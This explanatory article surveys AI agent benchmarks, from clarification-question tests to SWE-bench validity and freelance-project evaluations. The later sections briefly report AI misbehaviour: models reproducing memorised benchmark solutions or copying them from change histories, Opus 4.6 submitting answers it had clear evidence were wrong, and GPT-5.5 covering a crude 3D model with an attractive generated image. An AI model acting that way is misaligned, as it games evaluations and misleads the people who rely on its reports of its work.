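There is some reason for doubt. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 at launch on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and that the model it replaced had the same score. ARC Prize warns that its games, unlike most real situations, have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

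Scores also vary widely between models. In late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Grok 4.7 had 10.1%, though it scores 90.2% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test in which the model infers a rule from a few fixed pictures. The list gives 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6, so it evidently mixes results from the two harnesses. Some of the low scores might rise with better settings.

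### Environments that don't wait

An agent can play ARC-AGI-3 well and still be too slow for work where the environment changes on its own. In Terminal-Bench, for example, a program the agent started can keep running between the agent's actions. Meta's Gaia2 focuses on this kind of change. It runs on Agents Research Environments, a platform that Meta Superintelligence Labs introduced in *ARE* (2025) for building simulated worlds, each with its own applications, rules, tools and checks.

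According to *Gaia2* (2026), the environment evolves independently of what the agent does, and some tasks have time limits. Gaia2 tests search and the execution of instructions, and also requires agents to cope with noise, adapt to new events, meet deadlines and work with other agents. (It includes ambiguous requests as well, which are a separate problem.)

Suppose a user asks an agent to book dinner for six, and to change the booking if anybody drops out before 5:00. The restaurant accepts changes until 5:15. At 4:50, while the agent is comparing menus, a friend writes that she can't come. An agent that checks for messages only after it has finished comparing menus may miss the deadline, even if every decision it makes is correct. The same agent would succeed in an ordinary test that waits for its next action.

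Gaia2 grades tasks with a write-action verifier, a program that checks the actions that change something. In the dinner example, the agent could read the messages and menus in any order, but the verifier would check the booking and the later change. Checking only the final state might miss that an agent made three bookings and cancelled two. However, a verifier that grades individual actions may reject an unusual solution that works just as well.

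More thinking usually helps with a hard decision, but it also uses up time. A rough calculation shows how a deadline can reverse a ranking. Suppose a task takes five steps, all of which must be right:

| | Careful agent | Quick agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 2 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Chance of getting a step right | 95% | 80% |
| Success with no deadline | 77% | 33% |
| Success with a five-minute deadline | 0% | 33% |

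Neither agent is better in general. The best agent might think briefly about routine steps and longer about important ones, while still checking for new messages.

The Gaia2 researchers conclude that there are fundamental trade-offs between reasoning, efficiency and robustness. To include cost in the comparison, they plot how many scenarios an agent solves within a given budget $b$:

$$N(b)=\sum_i \mathbf{1}\,[\text{scenario } i \text{ solved and } \text{cost}_i<b]$$

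An expensive agent may solve almost no tasks on a small budget but more than any other agent on a large one. Its overall success rate would show only how well it does on the large budget. Plotting success against time instead of cost would show which agents can meet a particular deadline.

Gaia2's checks are also meant for training, since a program that can mark every action can also reward it. This helps developers but creates the same problem as with ARC-AGI-3. If a company trains an agent on Gaia2 or something very similar, a high score is weaker evidence of how the agent would handle new kinds of events.

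### Partial credit and finished jobs

OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, tests long jobs on a desktop computer, where the agent has to find information in files and websites and carry it from one program to another. It has 108 tasks, and a skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median one, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). Each task $i$ gets a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and *RSIAgent* (2026) defines two ways to combine the scores of $N$ tasks:

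$$\text{Partial}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i,\qquad \text{Binary}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\,[s_i=1]$$

The partial score gives credit for unfinished work, while the binary score counts only tasks with full marks.

Imagine that every task has ten steps worth a tenth of the marks each. An agent that always completes nine steps and always gets the tenth wrong has a partial score of 90% and a binary score of zero. If its errors fall at random instead, some tasks will be free of them:

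| Chance of getting each step right | Partial score | Binary score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The same steady improvement therefore looks gradual in the partial score but sudden in the number of finished tasks. Raising the success rate per step from 70% to 90% increases the partial score by less than a third, but multiplies the number of finished tasks by about twelve.

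In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. OpenAI later reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that score includes partial credit. Comparing the models requires scores on the same measure, so these figures don't show that Astra finished more than three times as many tasks. Its share of finished tasks could be anywhere from zero to 72.6%. In the ten-step example, a model that fully completed 20.6% of tasks would have a partial-credit score of about 85%, which is higher than Astra's. This doesn't mean that Opus did better, because the example assumes that errors fall at random, which isn't true of real errors.

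Partial credit can also mislead because a half-finished task is sometimes worse than one never started. The agent that cancelled an appointment before its booking tool failed had completed half the steps and left the customer worse off. A nearly complete draft of a report, however, may save a person most of the work.

Teams also run different versions of the test and give their agents different tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* used the June release with all 108 tasks, while *RSIAgent* used an August release and only the 82 tasks that work offline. One of those 82 had no valid score after a set-up failure, and the researchers counted it as zero, which can lower the total by up to 1.2 points. The main official results rely mostly on clicking and typing through the screen, but *LongHorizon-Harness* let its agent run commands on the same computer. An agent that edits a file with a command avoids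 much of the screen work that OSWorld 2.0 is meant to test.

### Household tasks

A robot has to handle unfamiliar and changing environments at once, since rooms differ and objects move when touched. On 25 November 2026, Artificial Analysis released AA-Robotics-Sim, in which a language model controls a simulated humanoid robot. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the model writes code to direct the robot, and a separate controller keeps the robot balanced. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, the model gets five practice runs and can save instructions for itself. It then has to do the task in scenes with a different layout and lighting.

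GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. GPT-6 Astra, which had done very well on ARC-AGI-3, scored 46.1. These scores include partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, so if each of those earned full marks, the other 39 averaged about 26 points.

Getting across a room was much easier than picking something up. All nine models earned full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse without moving them. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in total. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms. In a separate experiment, seven models broke a dish at least once, although the instructions said it was fragile.

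Artificial Analysis scored the models on a fixed scale and did not compare them with people. A person operating the same robot through the same code might also drop dishes, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the models and how much from the simulated hands and controls.

An experiment by Robocurve with physical robot arms suggests that a model's performance depends heavily on the controls it is given. The researchers asked a version of OpenAI's Astra to stand three bottles upright. With the original software, the model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. They then let it adjust the speed of movements and send several commands per response instead of one. It succeeded in all 10 attempts, the median time fell to 4 minutes, and the average cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a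 difference in success this large about one time in thirty.

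## Ambiguous and incomplete instructions

In the robot tests, the instructions specified exactly what to do with the bottles and the dishes. But people who delegate office work often leave something out, and the agent then has to look it up, guess or ask. Researchers call an instruction underspecified when it lacks information needed to do the task as intended.

Suppose a manager writes to an agent on a Wednesday, "Order a cake for Sam's birthday next Friday and send it to his office." This instruction has four kinds of gap.

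| Kind of gap | In the cake order | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Words with two readings | "Next Friday" could be in two days or in nine | Look for something that settles it, and otherwise ask |
| Missing, but possible to look up | Sam's office address is in the staff directory | Look it up |
| Missing, and only the user knows | How much the manager wants to spend | Ask, or choose a modest cake and say so |
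| Unstated standard | The cake should arrive before everyone goes home | Meet the standard without asking |

The right response depends on what the agent has access to as well as on the wording. If the staff calendar lists Sam's birthday, the agent can look up which Friday the manager meant. Unstated standards are the hardest to test, because someone has to decide what any competent worker would know. (METR counts unstated scoring as a form of messiness, and people who review code have unwritten standards of their own.)

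### When a question is worth asking

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's default reading is right, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and $c$ the cost of a question, all in the user's time. Guessing costs $(1-p)L$ on average, so the agent should ask when

$$(1-p)L>c$$

With a question that costs five minutes, the average cost of guessing compares as follows:

| Cost of an error | 70% sure | 95% sure |
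|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 18 minutes, so ask | 3 minutes, so guess |
| 600 minutes, because nobody can undo it | 180 minutes, so ask | 30 minutes, so ask |

The break-even confidence is $p=1-c/L$. The agent should ask unless it is at least 92% sure when an error would lose 60 minutes, or over 99% sure when an error would lose 600 minutes.

The formula assumes that the user can answer. If a question gets a useful answer with probability $r$, asking is worthwhile when $r(1-p)L>c$. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, treats whether users can answer a question separately from whether the missing information matters.

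An agent can also guess and tell the user what it guessed. If it writes "I've ordered the cake for this Friday, and the bakery accepts changes until tonight", a wrong guess might waste 10 minutes instead of 60. At 70% confidence, the average time lost by guessing falls to three minutes, which is less than the time lost by asking a question.

Several small doubts can together justify a question even when none would alone. If an instruction has four independent gaps and the agent is 95% sure about each, it has only an 81% chance of getting all four right. If any mistake wastes 60 minutes, guessing wastes 11 minutes on average, so one five-minute message about all four gaps would be worth sending. With only one gap, guessing would waste three minutes on average, which is less than the message would take.

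None of this helps an agent that doesn't notice that an instruction is unclear. If it never considers that "next Friday" has two readings, it acts as if $p$ were 1 and won't ask, however serious an error would be.

### LHAW and controlled removal

*LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows; Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice gaps in their instructions. It removes information from the instructions for long tasks that agents can at least partly do. The tasks come from three existing benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; SWE-Bench Pro, which involves repairing real code; and MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many different tools.

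A language model splits each instruction into pieces and sorts them into four dimensions:

- **Goal** is what to produce. "Write the summary" doesn't say for whom or how long.
- **Constraint** covers rules and limits. "Book a reasonable flight" gives no budget.
- **Input** is where the material comes from. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't say where it is.
- **Context** is background knowledge. "Send the report to the team" assumes that the reader knows which team.

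The model also rates how badly a wrong value would damage the task (criticality) and how easily an agent could work out the right one (guessability), each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The best pieces to remove are those with the highest criticality × (1 − guessability). The name of an output file might score 1, because an agent can't guess it. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder would score at most 0.5.

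These ratings are only predictions. In one payroll task, the researchers deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but the agent still had the attendance data, the pay rates and a request for a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column. Many people would guess the calculation from these.

Pu and colleagues therefore run agents on each altered task, usually three times. They call the gap outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed and the results vary, and benign if every run succeeds. They discard an altered task if all runs reach the same answer and a language model judges that this answer satisfies the new instruction. For example, changing "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users" creates a different task rather than an unclear one.

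The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The check is weakest for TheAgentCompany, where agents often fail even with full instructions. Models solved only 45% to 63% of the original tasks behind its outcome-critical variants in at least one of three attempts. An agent with a 30% chance of success fails three times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these gaps in the instructions may not matter.

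### Who asks, and what it gains them

The results below are for MCP-Atlas, where the check is more convincing because all three reference models had solved every original task at least once. Success rates are pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Full instructions | Gap, can't ask | Gap, can ask | Share of runs with a question | Tasks regained per 100 questions |
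|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 15 |

GPT-5.2 asked the most and regained no more than Sonnet did with far fewer questions. (The published asking rates look too high. Sonnet asked 186 questions in 300 runs, so it can't have asked in more than 62% of them.)

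On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 81% of runs, which raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in 11% of runs and its success rate did not improve, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet still solved 45% of the outcome-critical variants without asking, so whether a variant counts as outcome-critical depends on which agent is used to check it.

Agents in this study were also warned in their instructions that the task might be missing critical information, and were told to ask for it. People at work rarely begin a request that way, so these rates may overstate how often the same models would ask unprompted.

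Models can adjust how many questions they ask if told how willing the user is to be interrupted. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It asked the waiting user 266 questions, which raised its average partial score by 25.6 points, and the executive 124, which raised it by 16.7. With no description of the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points, so the 80 extra questions it asked the waiting user added little.

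### When the answer arrives

The cost of a wrong guess usually grows as an agent builds on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit on the value $V$ of an answer at time $t$:

$$V(t)\le V(0)\,\big(1-C(t)\big)$$

Here $C(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. They expected a missing goal to affect nearly every action from the start, and a missing input to affect only the steps that use it.

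To measure this separately from the skill of noticing gaps, they stopped the agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information themselves. They took 84 of the LHAW variants and measured how many actions each model needed with full instructions. Then, in separate runs, they sent the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions, worded like an afterthought from the user ("By the way, I should have mentioned…"). The experiment, including two comparison conditions, took over 6,000 runs across four models.

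On MCP-Atlas, the pass@3 rates were:

| Missing information | Full instructions | Answer at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Context | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between the 10% and 30% marks. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action, and the practical advice is to settle the goal before starting. Information about inputs lost value more gradually. We can't see an effect of timing in the constraint row, because agents did just as badly with full instructions. The context row has only five task-model pairs and the goal row only 18, so the goal row's drop from 78% to 50% is a change from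 14 successes to 9.

In Gulati and colleagues' results on SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, constraints, inputs and context all beat no answer, which contradicts their claim that an answer to any kind of question after the halfway point is worse than none. When goal information arrived 90% of the way through, the success rate was 71%, compared with 46% for no answer. One possible reason is that an agent can rewrite code, so earlier actions commit it less than the formula assumes. In a few of these tasks, though, the full-instruction run took a single action, so all five answer times were the same.

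In a separate set of 300 sessions, agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and Sonnet in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Sonnet's came at the halfway point. The tasks were from TheAgentCompany. In the LHAW study, Sonnet had asked in 79% of runs on tasks from the same benchmark. The two studies selected different tasks and used different protocols, so how often an agent asks depends on the set-up as well as the model.

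Asking first isn't always best, because an agent may ask for something it could have found by looking. In the cake example, the agent should settle the date before contacting a bakery but check the directory before asking for Sam's address.

### Counting needless and missed questions

If a test rewards only finished tasks, an agent has no reason to limit its questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) penalises both needless questions and missed ones. Its 300 tasks, half software repair and half database queries, contain 1,131 flaws that experts added by hand. About 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California that names schools in the south.

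Many gaps in instructions appear only once the agent starts work. A request to count "quick pit stops" looks clear until the agent finds that the database doesn't define "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could examine the database, but 11% when it could only read the request and ask questions.

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. The score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

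$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps in its instructions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two, 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 29% |
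| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 43% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 29% | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56% | 18% | 28% | 4% |

Small differences in the last column mean little because Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard gives margins of error of about five points. It ranks Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro joint first but doesn't list GPT-5.5.

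With all the information supplied, the four models that Trinh and colleagues tested this way solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks. The researchers attribute the lower scores with missing information to poor judgement about when to ask. That explanation is mostly fair, but the test design magnifies the drop, because a task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every gap. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all 3.8 gaps in an average task only 43% of the time.

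Agents don't always ask for help when they notice a problem. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 failures on database tasks in which Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong objective or made something up, although it could have asked for help. In eight of them, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, whatever $L$ and $c$ are. For a bank transfer, a missed question matters far more than a needless one, so a bank might prefer the model with higher recall even if its Ask-F1 were lower. The score also penalizes bundled questions by counting a question that covers several gaps as resolving at most one, although by the earlier calculation, one message about four small doubts can be the best choice.

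The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question that found a gap, lost 0.1 for each one that didn't, and gained up to one more point depending on the share of gaps it found. With four gaps, a new question raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. Training improved Ask-F1 and the number of tasks solved, and training on database tasks also improved performance on software tasks, and vice versa. The test used only 30 tasks of each kind.

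Every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent avoids asking questions when a request is clear. *CLEAT* (2026) reports results on a test with both vague and clear instructions. Its trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of all cases. Other methods that asked for clarification on vague instructions equally often differed considerably in how often they judged correctly.

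### Users who always know the answer

Most of these tests replace the user with a language model. In LHAW, that model is given the complete instruction and a list of what is missing, so it can always supply the exact detail. A real manager may not have decided some details yet, such as how much to spend on a cake.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the scripted customers in τ-bench, the customer-service test, with 31 simulated customers. The simulated customers gave complete information early, expressed little real uncertainty and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Because the people were also following a script, customers with real problems might differ even more from the simulated ones.

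*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so no simple correction will fix these errors. Simulated users matched real users least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

Pu and colleagues limited the problem on MCP-Atlas by telling the simulated user not to guess, and to say it couldn't remember when asked about anything outside the original instruction. This prevents invented answers, but the user still knows every missing detail. HiL-Bench allows only two replies, the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". That makes the scoring repeatable, but it may understate what agents would achieve with a real colleague, who would probably ask what the agent meant if a question was too broad.

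*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much agents would gain from answers to their questions, without using a simulated user. It tested five models, each in four harnesses, on 48 tasks with full instructions and with six kinds of gap, for 20,160 runs in total. Nobody answered the agents' questions. If an agent asked one, the study replaced the result of that run with the same agent's average on the same task with full instructions. Suppose an agent asks in 40% of its runs, succeeds in 10% of those, and succeeds 70% of the time with full instructions. The estimated gain from answers is 0.4 × (70 − 10), or 24 percentage points. This estimate is generous because it assumes that any question, however narrow, would bring back all the missing information.

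### Natural vagueness and reasonable alternatives

Real people tend to omit details they consider obvious, which are often easy to guess. LHAW tends to remove details that are critical and hard to guess, so asking for clarification is the right choice more often than it may be in practice. Deleting a detail can also leave an obvious gap that a real instruction wouldn't have. In one spreadsheet task, removing "horizontally centered" left the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells".

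LHAW can also replace a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", which can sound more natural than deleting it. One model's success on TheAgentCompany fell to 19% with vague phrases, compared with 30% with deletions. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may notice a missing detail but interpret a vague phrase with a confident guess. Huang and colleagues instead found that missing information did more harm than ambiguous information, whether it concerned goals, context or constraints. Their vague versions may have left more clues.

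Rewording an instruction doesn't always make it unclear, either. *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, changes "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" to "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'", which most programmers would still read as a request to sort. HiL-Bench uses human writers, bans obvious placeholders and puts each task through five or six rounds of human review. This is probably the most realistic of these methods, but also the most laborious.

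An agent can lose marks for a sensible choice when a benchmark accepts only one reading of the instructions. The same spreadsheet task originally asked for sky-blue headers with the colour code #87CEEB. One reworded version asks for "an appropriate color", so an agent that picks pale green has followed the instruction. LHAW's filter for new tasks might not catch this, because it checks whether all runs reach the same answer. If three runs choose three acceptable colours, their disagreement makes the missing detail look critical.

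HiL-Bench avoids much of this unfairness by requiring each gap to have one exact answer that agents can't find or guess. Its rules exclude common defaults, such as retrying three times, because an experienced developer could guess them. But these requirements keep $p$ close to zero, so the benchmark never tests the harder decision of whether to proceed when the agent is 95% sure. LHAW's benign variants include such cases. On MCP-Atlas, models solved 90% to 100% of them without asking.

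AM-Bench raises the same issue for rules, because it scores agents against the original constraints even when the instructions no longer mention them. Unclear or missing constraints lowered compliance by 73 percentage points but task completion by only 2. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would prevent few of these violations. Whether an agent deserves blame depends on the rule. A competent worker would stay out of a file of passwords without being told, but might have no reason to suspect that an ordinary folder is off limits.

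Evaluators could separate these cases by giving the unclear instructions to several skilled people. If nearly all of them choose the same reading or follow the same unwritten rule, it is fair to expect an agent to do so too. If they disagree, evaluators could accept any reasonable reading that the agent states openly, and require a question only where a wrong choice would have serious consequences. LHAW, HiL-Bench and AM-Bench currently give no credit for stating an assumption, although this often takes less of the user's time and effort than answering a question.

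## Do benchmark scores carry over to real work?

A benchmark that accepts only one reading of an unclear instruction can reject good work. Benchmarks can also accept bad work, because most agentic scores come from programs that check only what their writers thought of and could express in code. Such a program can confirm that a function returns the right number, but it can't easily check whether the documentation makes sense or how hard the function will be for someone else to change. Clients and colleagues judge these things too, so comparing their judgments with the scores shows how much the scores leave out.

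### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

In open-source projects, contributors propose changes as pull requests (PRs), and maintainers decide whether to merge them into the shared code. Many coding benchmarks reuse old PRs. The agent gets the original issue (a bug report or feature request), and automated tests check its solution.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 issues from two large projects. Each issue had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to merge.

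Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one didn't implement the main function correctly. But four is a very small sample. Even if maintainers would merge half of all patches (proposed code changes) that pass, they would reject four in a row one time in 16.

Code that nobody would merge can still be useful. The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair a submission, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Both are well below the 1.3 hours the maintainers needed to do the work themselves. But the repair times are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, and they exclude the time spent instructing the agent.

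A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and they didn't know which patches came from people.

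The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some rejections reflect strict or inconsistent reviewing. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a 34% acceptance rate into an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

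The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were equally strict with both groups. If they recognised some of the human patches, they may have been more lenient with those, which would make the AI patches look worse than they were. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their code. METR says better instructions might fix many of the problems. But it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault among the passing submissions in 2025.

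Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were only badly written. Most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Scores under human review also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap between the two scores, but it doesn't establish whether the gap is growing.

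### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can be unfair to agents as well as too generous. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by asking engineers to remove unfair tasks from an older collection. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

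In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints (labels for the kind of data a function expects). The tests require a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests covered features beyond those in the instructions. One instruction describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original human patch fixed three bugs and the tests check for all three.

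METR found much less of this problem. Its maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two results conflict less than they appear to, partly because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests should be most common among those. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed. METR's failed patches came partly from weaker models, and a patch can be wrong even when the test is unfair. With only 27 issues, the true rate of wrongly rejected work could be almost 20%.

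Unfair tests lower the score of an agent that works from the instructions alone, but help one that has seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the official solution or exact details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned both a setting that the tests required but the instructions didn't, and the software version that introduced it.

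OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation because about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

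The best model's score had meanwhile risen to 80.3%. The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, so at least 14 points of that score must come from broken tasks. The automated review found fewer broken tasks, which lowers the minimum to about 8 points. Some broken tasks are too easy, because their tests barely check the requested feature and let incomplete fixes pass. Models may have earned more of these points by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' change histories. Correcting a score for these errors is difficult, because they can both raise and lower it, by different amounts for different models.

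### What insiders know

Better tests would not supply the knowledge that people pick up by working on a project. METR's five internal code issues showed early on how much this knowledge can matter. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted the issues. Maintainers gave each solution 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed changes first, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong.

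The outside contractors were much slower than the maintainers and sometimes did worse work. On one issue that a maintainer finished in 20 minutes, a contractor spent 113 minutes and scored only 0.25. No model completed the job of adding comments to ten files, and the average scores suggest that one attempt earned 0.25 and the rest earned nothing. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on all five attempts at another job that took a maintainer five minutes, so a model can do at least some tasks without inside knowledge.

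Tacit knowledge is what people have learned from experience and never written down. For the commenting job, a maintainer might know which lines confuse newcomers, why a strange piece of code has to stay, and how much explanation colleagues want. An agent could read all ten files without learning any of this. Outside contractors also lack this knowledge, which is probably why Kwa and colleagues found that contractors' times predicted the models' success better than maintainers' times did.

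Judging the work also takes inside knowledge. Different maintainers' scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. This is a reason for some caution about the 2025 study of 18 issues, in which METR's researchers, not the projects' maintainers, reviewed the work.

Missing context doesn't explain every rejection, however. The two projects in that study hold their discussions in public and document their rules thoroughly, and METR judged that agents could solve the issues without private information. The agent could have looked up the documentation standards but often failed to meet them. A company can fix a lack of context by writing down what its staff know, but if an agent doesn't apply rules it can read, it needs better instructions, a separate check or a better model.

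### Freelance projects and professional tasks

Coding is only one kind of work, and it is unusually easy to test automatically. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents could complete whole freelance projects. They bought past work, mainly from professionals on the online marketplace Upwork, and kept 240 projects worth about $144,000 in total. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and the input files, and human judges compare its work with what the professional delivered.

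To pass, the agent's version must be at least as good as the professional's, and good enough for a reasonable client to accept as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional, so they now ask judges for an overall verdict. They report that judges agree more than 94% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because agents pass only 2.5% of projects. Two judges who each passed 2.5% at random would agree 95% of the time.

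When the benchmark was released in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results and compares human judges with an automated judge, an AI agent that opened the files in professional software and inspected them.

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
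| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | not reported |

The researchers had adjusted the automated judge to match people's verdicts on the earlier models. It still ranked the newer models well but greatly overrated them. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to supply an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. Its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, but only someone who opened the 3D file would notice.

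Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of 240 projects. An earlier figure of 16.1%, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, covered only the 218 projects that judges had finished scoring. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is only five projects. Better harnesses account for some of the rise since 2025. The newer agents could work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because its tokens cost more.

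GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, gives much higher figures. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals based them on their own work. The two benchmarks compare as follows:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Past projects, mostly from freelancers | Tasks that professionals wrote for the test |
| Typical product | 3D model, video, floor plan or app | Document, spreadsheet or presentation |
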